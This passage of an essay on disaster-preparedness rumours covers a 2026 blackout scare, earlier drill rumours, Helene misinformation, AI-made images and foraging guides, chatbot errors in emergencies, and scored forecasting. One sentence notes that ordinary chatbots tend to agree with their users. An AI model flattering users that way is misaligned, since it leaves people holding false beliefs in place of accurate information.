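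The rumour spread widely in Spanish as well as English. ABC News' *Misinformation about a FEMA test leveraged distrust in Spanish-speaking communities* (2026) cites an analysis by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas of more than 2,200 Spanish-language posts and articles about a worldwide outage. These posts and articles drew over 95 million views in a week. The claims spread furthest when mainstream and clickbait-style outlets used alarming headlines, which their own articles often contradicted.

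Video views are a poor measure of belief, since one person can watch ten videos without believing any of them. Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist at the University of Miami, told Watford that most conspiracy theories fade as the news moves on. The alert test took place on 17 November, and no national blackout followed. Briceño (2026) reported in *No evidence that a U.S. blackout is expected Nov. 17* that one Spanish-language TikTok post had already claimed that the blackout had begun.

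### Two earlier versions of the same story

Regular readers of prepper forums could have recognised the way a military exercise became a blackout rumour in 2017. The amateur radio association ARRL announced that the US military would hold a communications exercise from 4 to 6 November, "once again" simulating a very bad day. FactCheck.org's *Is the Department of Defense planning a drill* traces how InfoWars suggested a link with antifascist protests, and another site then described a "National Blackout Drill". Johnston (2017), in *Fake Rumors Predicted Nationwide Power Outage*, reported that a Facebook video had presented the exercise as an electromagnetic pulse that would shut down the power grid. The grid kept working that weekend.

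Amateur radio operators were well placed to correct this, because many of them knew about the exercise and understood that it would only simulate a power failure. The words "once again" were also a useful clue, because they referred to earlier exercises that had not caused a disaster. But local knowledge helps only if it spreads with the rumour, and here the most alarming phrase spread further than the explanation.

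The 2023 version began with a more serious fact, reported by *The New York Times*, that American officials were hunting for Chinese malware in networks controlling power, water and communications for military bases. *The White House did not issue ‘official’ warning about imminent attack* (Tuquero, 2023) describes a viral video whose speaker presented this as an official warning that something big was about to happen. The speaker told viewers to get a generator, fill their petrol and water tanks and stockpile food.

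The malware was a good reason to worry about the grid over several years, but not to expect an attack that week. In all three stories, people treated evidence that officials were preparing for something as evidence that it was about to happen. Anyone assessing a new rumour should check whether the original document gives a date for the disaster or only for the drill.

### Vance's reassurance and the preppers' replies

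JD Vance told Fox News on 16 November that Americans didn't need to build bunkers or stock up on food and water. A prepper known online as Krystal, the "Queen of Doomsday", answered in a video, "Yes, we should be preparing." She told Lotz that she didn't want to spread fear, and that each prepared person is one fewer to worry about in a crisis.

A person can reasonably accept both Vance's forecast that no crisis was coming and Krystal's advice. Vance was mainly answering a question about the recent outages, and Watford reports that he added in the same interview that "you have to be prepared for everything". Krystal was talking about preparation in general.

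Vance was wrong to suggest that households didn't need supplies because no crisis was in sight. *JD Vance says Americans don't need to stock up* (John, 2026) compares his answer with the advice of American allies such as Germany, which recommends ten days of supplies. A risk expert at Carnegie Mellon University told John that Washington's reassurance worked only to the extent that the public trusted it. Some people who already distrusted Vance may have bought more after hearing him.

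Vance could have said that officials had no evidence of a coming blackout, that three days of water was sensible anyway, and that there was no need to buy it that week. This would have reassured people without asking them to rely on the government to foresee every disaster. The experts consulted by Santucci and Yancey-Bragg (2026) in *'Be prepared for everything'* similarly thought that a small store of essentials was always a good idea, but that bunkers and months of supplies weren't necessary.

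### Who earns money from a warning

Briceño found that the TikTok account behind one fake video of President Donald Trump was using it to promote cryptocurrency. Someone had altered a clip from a 9 November news conference so that Trump seemed to announce a 90-day blackout. Platt describes another version, in which someone had changed Trump's voice and mouth movements in footage of remarks he gave at the Lincoln Memorial on 2 November. That video also ended by promoting cryptocurrency.

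Most people who profit from warnings are more honest than that. Survival retailers sell useful goods, and Krystal spends about five hours a day coaching new preppers. Her online engagement more than doubled during the scare. But people who earn money or attention from fear benefit whether or not the disaster arrives. If a £200 radio sits unused for ten years, the buyer bears the cost, so the seller has little financial reason to correct an exaggerated forecast.

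News outlets also have an incentive to exaggerate, because frightening headlines bring in readers. Governments have the opposite incentive, since officials want to avoid empty shelves and may play down a real danger. A financial interest is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't make a warning false. It helps to ask whether the person would give the same advice if nobody bought anything, as someone who suggests filling old bottles from the tap probably would.

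### Rumours after Hurricane Helene

False warnings mostly waste money before a disaster, but during one they can also keep people from getting help. After Helene struck western North Carolina in September 2024, rumours spread that FEMA would give survivors only $750 and was confiscating donations, and that the government planned to seize the damaged village of Chimney Rock for its lithium. The $750 was a first payment for urgent needs such as food, and survivors could apply for far more to repair their homes.

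A resident who believed the rumour might not apply, and could lose thousands of dollars. FEMA's head, Deanne Criswell, said that false claims were making survivors afraid to seek help and demoralising relief workers. The agency had to publish corrections while still trying to reach people. Chuck Edwards, the Republican congressman for much of the area, also published a long list of rebuttals, which may have persuaded constituents who distrusted the Democratic administration.

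The best-documented interruption began on 12 October, when some federal teams stopped work in Rutherford County after a report that truckloads of armed militia were "hunting" FEMA staff. FEMA also temporarily replaced some door-to-door visits with fixed sites, which were harder for residents without transport to reach. Police arrested one armed man on suspicion of threatening relief workers. The sheriff's office found that he had acted alone and that there were no truckloads of militia.

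A real threat had therefore grown into a rumour among the officials themselves. Their pause was understandable, because they lost a day or two of visits to a false alarm, but people could have died if they had ignored a real threat. Nobody has published a reliable count of how many residents got help late or never applied because of the rumours, so the total harm is unknown.

### AI-generated images, guides and advice

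AI-generated images also circulated after Helene. The best known showed a crying girl in a boat with a puppy. Some people who shared it said afterwards that it didn't matter whether the picture was real, because it represented real suffering. The image probably did less direct harm than the lie about the $750, because it didn't cause anyone to miss a grant. But a fake picture of a flooded road or a stranded family could send rescuers to the wrong place, and people who have seen many fakes may ignore a real one.

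Written guides can be more dangerous. In 2023 Amazon shoppers found wild mushroom foraging books that appeared to be written by AI, and the New York Mycological Society warned people to buy only books by known authors. A beginner can't safely test such a book, because some deadly mushrooms cause no symptoms for hours. A prepper who stores a guide for use in a blackout should ask an experienced forager to check it beforehand.

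Chatbots have sometimes given wrong information during emergencies. After an earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula in July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok told some users that a tsunami warning for Hawaii was over when it was still in force. The official warning centre is a much better source in such cases because it decides when the warning ends.

In an experiment on medical advice, a University of Oxford team led by Andrew Bean gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them what was wrong and what to do, with options from home care to calling an ambulance. The AI models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when tested alone, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35%. They also chose the right course of action no more often than people who used a search engine or their own knowledge.

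One reason was that people left important symptoms out of their questions. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old. Newer models know more and may ask better questions. But the result shows that we can't use a model's score on medical tests to predict how much it would help a frightened person at home. Researchers should repeat the experiment with current models and with participants who are under stress and have poor reception and a low battery.

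AI can also help people reject a rumour. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with a chatbot, which answered their evidence point by point. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The researchers had told the chatbot to argue against the theory, so an ordinary chatbot that tends to agree with its user might not reduce belief as much. A person who suspected a blackout could still ask for the FCC notice and read it without having to trust the chatbot.

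### What scored forecasts add

Sentinel, a small team of forecasters who look for signs of global catastrophe, publishes regular news summaries with its members' probabilities for particular events. If a forecaster gives a 5% chance that a named event will happen by a given date, anyone can later check whether it happened, whereas a forum post that "something is brewing" is too vague to be proved wrong.

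One common measure is the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who was 80% sure that a 90-day blackout would start on 17 November would score 0.64 for that forecast, while someone who gave it 1% would score 0.0001.

The 100 threats from the earlier example show what the score can and can't measure.

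| Forecaster's rule | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 100% after every forum alarm, 0% otherwise | 0.296 |
| 0% for everything | 0.0200 |
| 2% for everything | 0.0196 |
| 5.8% after an alarm, 0.3% otherwise | 0.0190 |

Someone who believes every alarm scores very badly. But the best forecaster scores almost the same as someone who says that nothing will ever happen, because real threats are so rare. The difference between those two matters a great deal to a household, because only the best forecaster can help it decide when to buy the £20 of supplies. Readers should therefore also check how often a group gave a higher probability to the threats that turned out to be real.

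Skilled forecasters can miss important events too. On 20 February 2020 the "superforecasters" at Good Judgment, a company that selects people for their past accuracy, gave a 3% chance that the world would have more than 200,000 Covid-19 cases a month later, which it did. Many forum users had been more worried and were closer to the truth. We can measure the superforecasters' mistake because they gave a number, whereas forum users left thousands of opinions with no agreed probability.

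Forums and forecasters could help each other, because a forum has many more people to notice an odd report or test a claim about a generator, and a team like Sentinel could provide a second check before anyone does something expensive. A forum could also keep a public list of its main warnings, with a probability, a deadline and the eventual outcome for each, so that after two or three years members would know whose warnings had been worth following.

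### Lists without reasons

Readers who compare prepper and government preparedness lists often complain that the lists cover what to buy but rarely include which danger each item is for, how likely that danger is or how much the item would help. Without that information, a reader can't judge whether a water filter is a better buy than a smoke alarm. Someone who started from the main causes of death might decide to spend the money on exercise or vegetables instead.

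The case many preppers would make for all-hazards preparation is a good reason to store water but a weaker one to stock specialised items. Potassium iodide tablets protect the thyroid from radioactive iodine and are useless in an ordinary blackout, so a guide that recommends them should explain who lives close enough to a nuclear plant to need them. The same applies to respirators, which many general checklists leave out even though governments stockpile them for health workers.

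LessWrong's advice thread in February 2020 asked contributors to explain every suggestion. The explanations could still be wrong, as with the suggestion to buy copper tape because people might catch the virus from surfaces. But readers who knew this reason could drop the tape when research showed that such infection was rare. Without the explanation, the advice could have stayed on lists for years.

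Writers could explain each item in a line or two, giving its price, the failure it guards against and who can do without it. They could also begin with questions, such as what a family would eat if the shops closed tomorrow and how long that food would last. A household that answers these questions may find that it already has a week of food but no way to open the tins without power.
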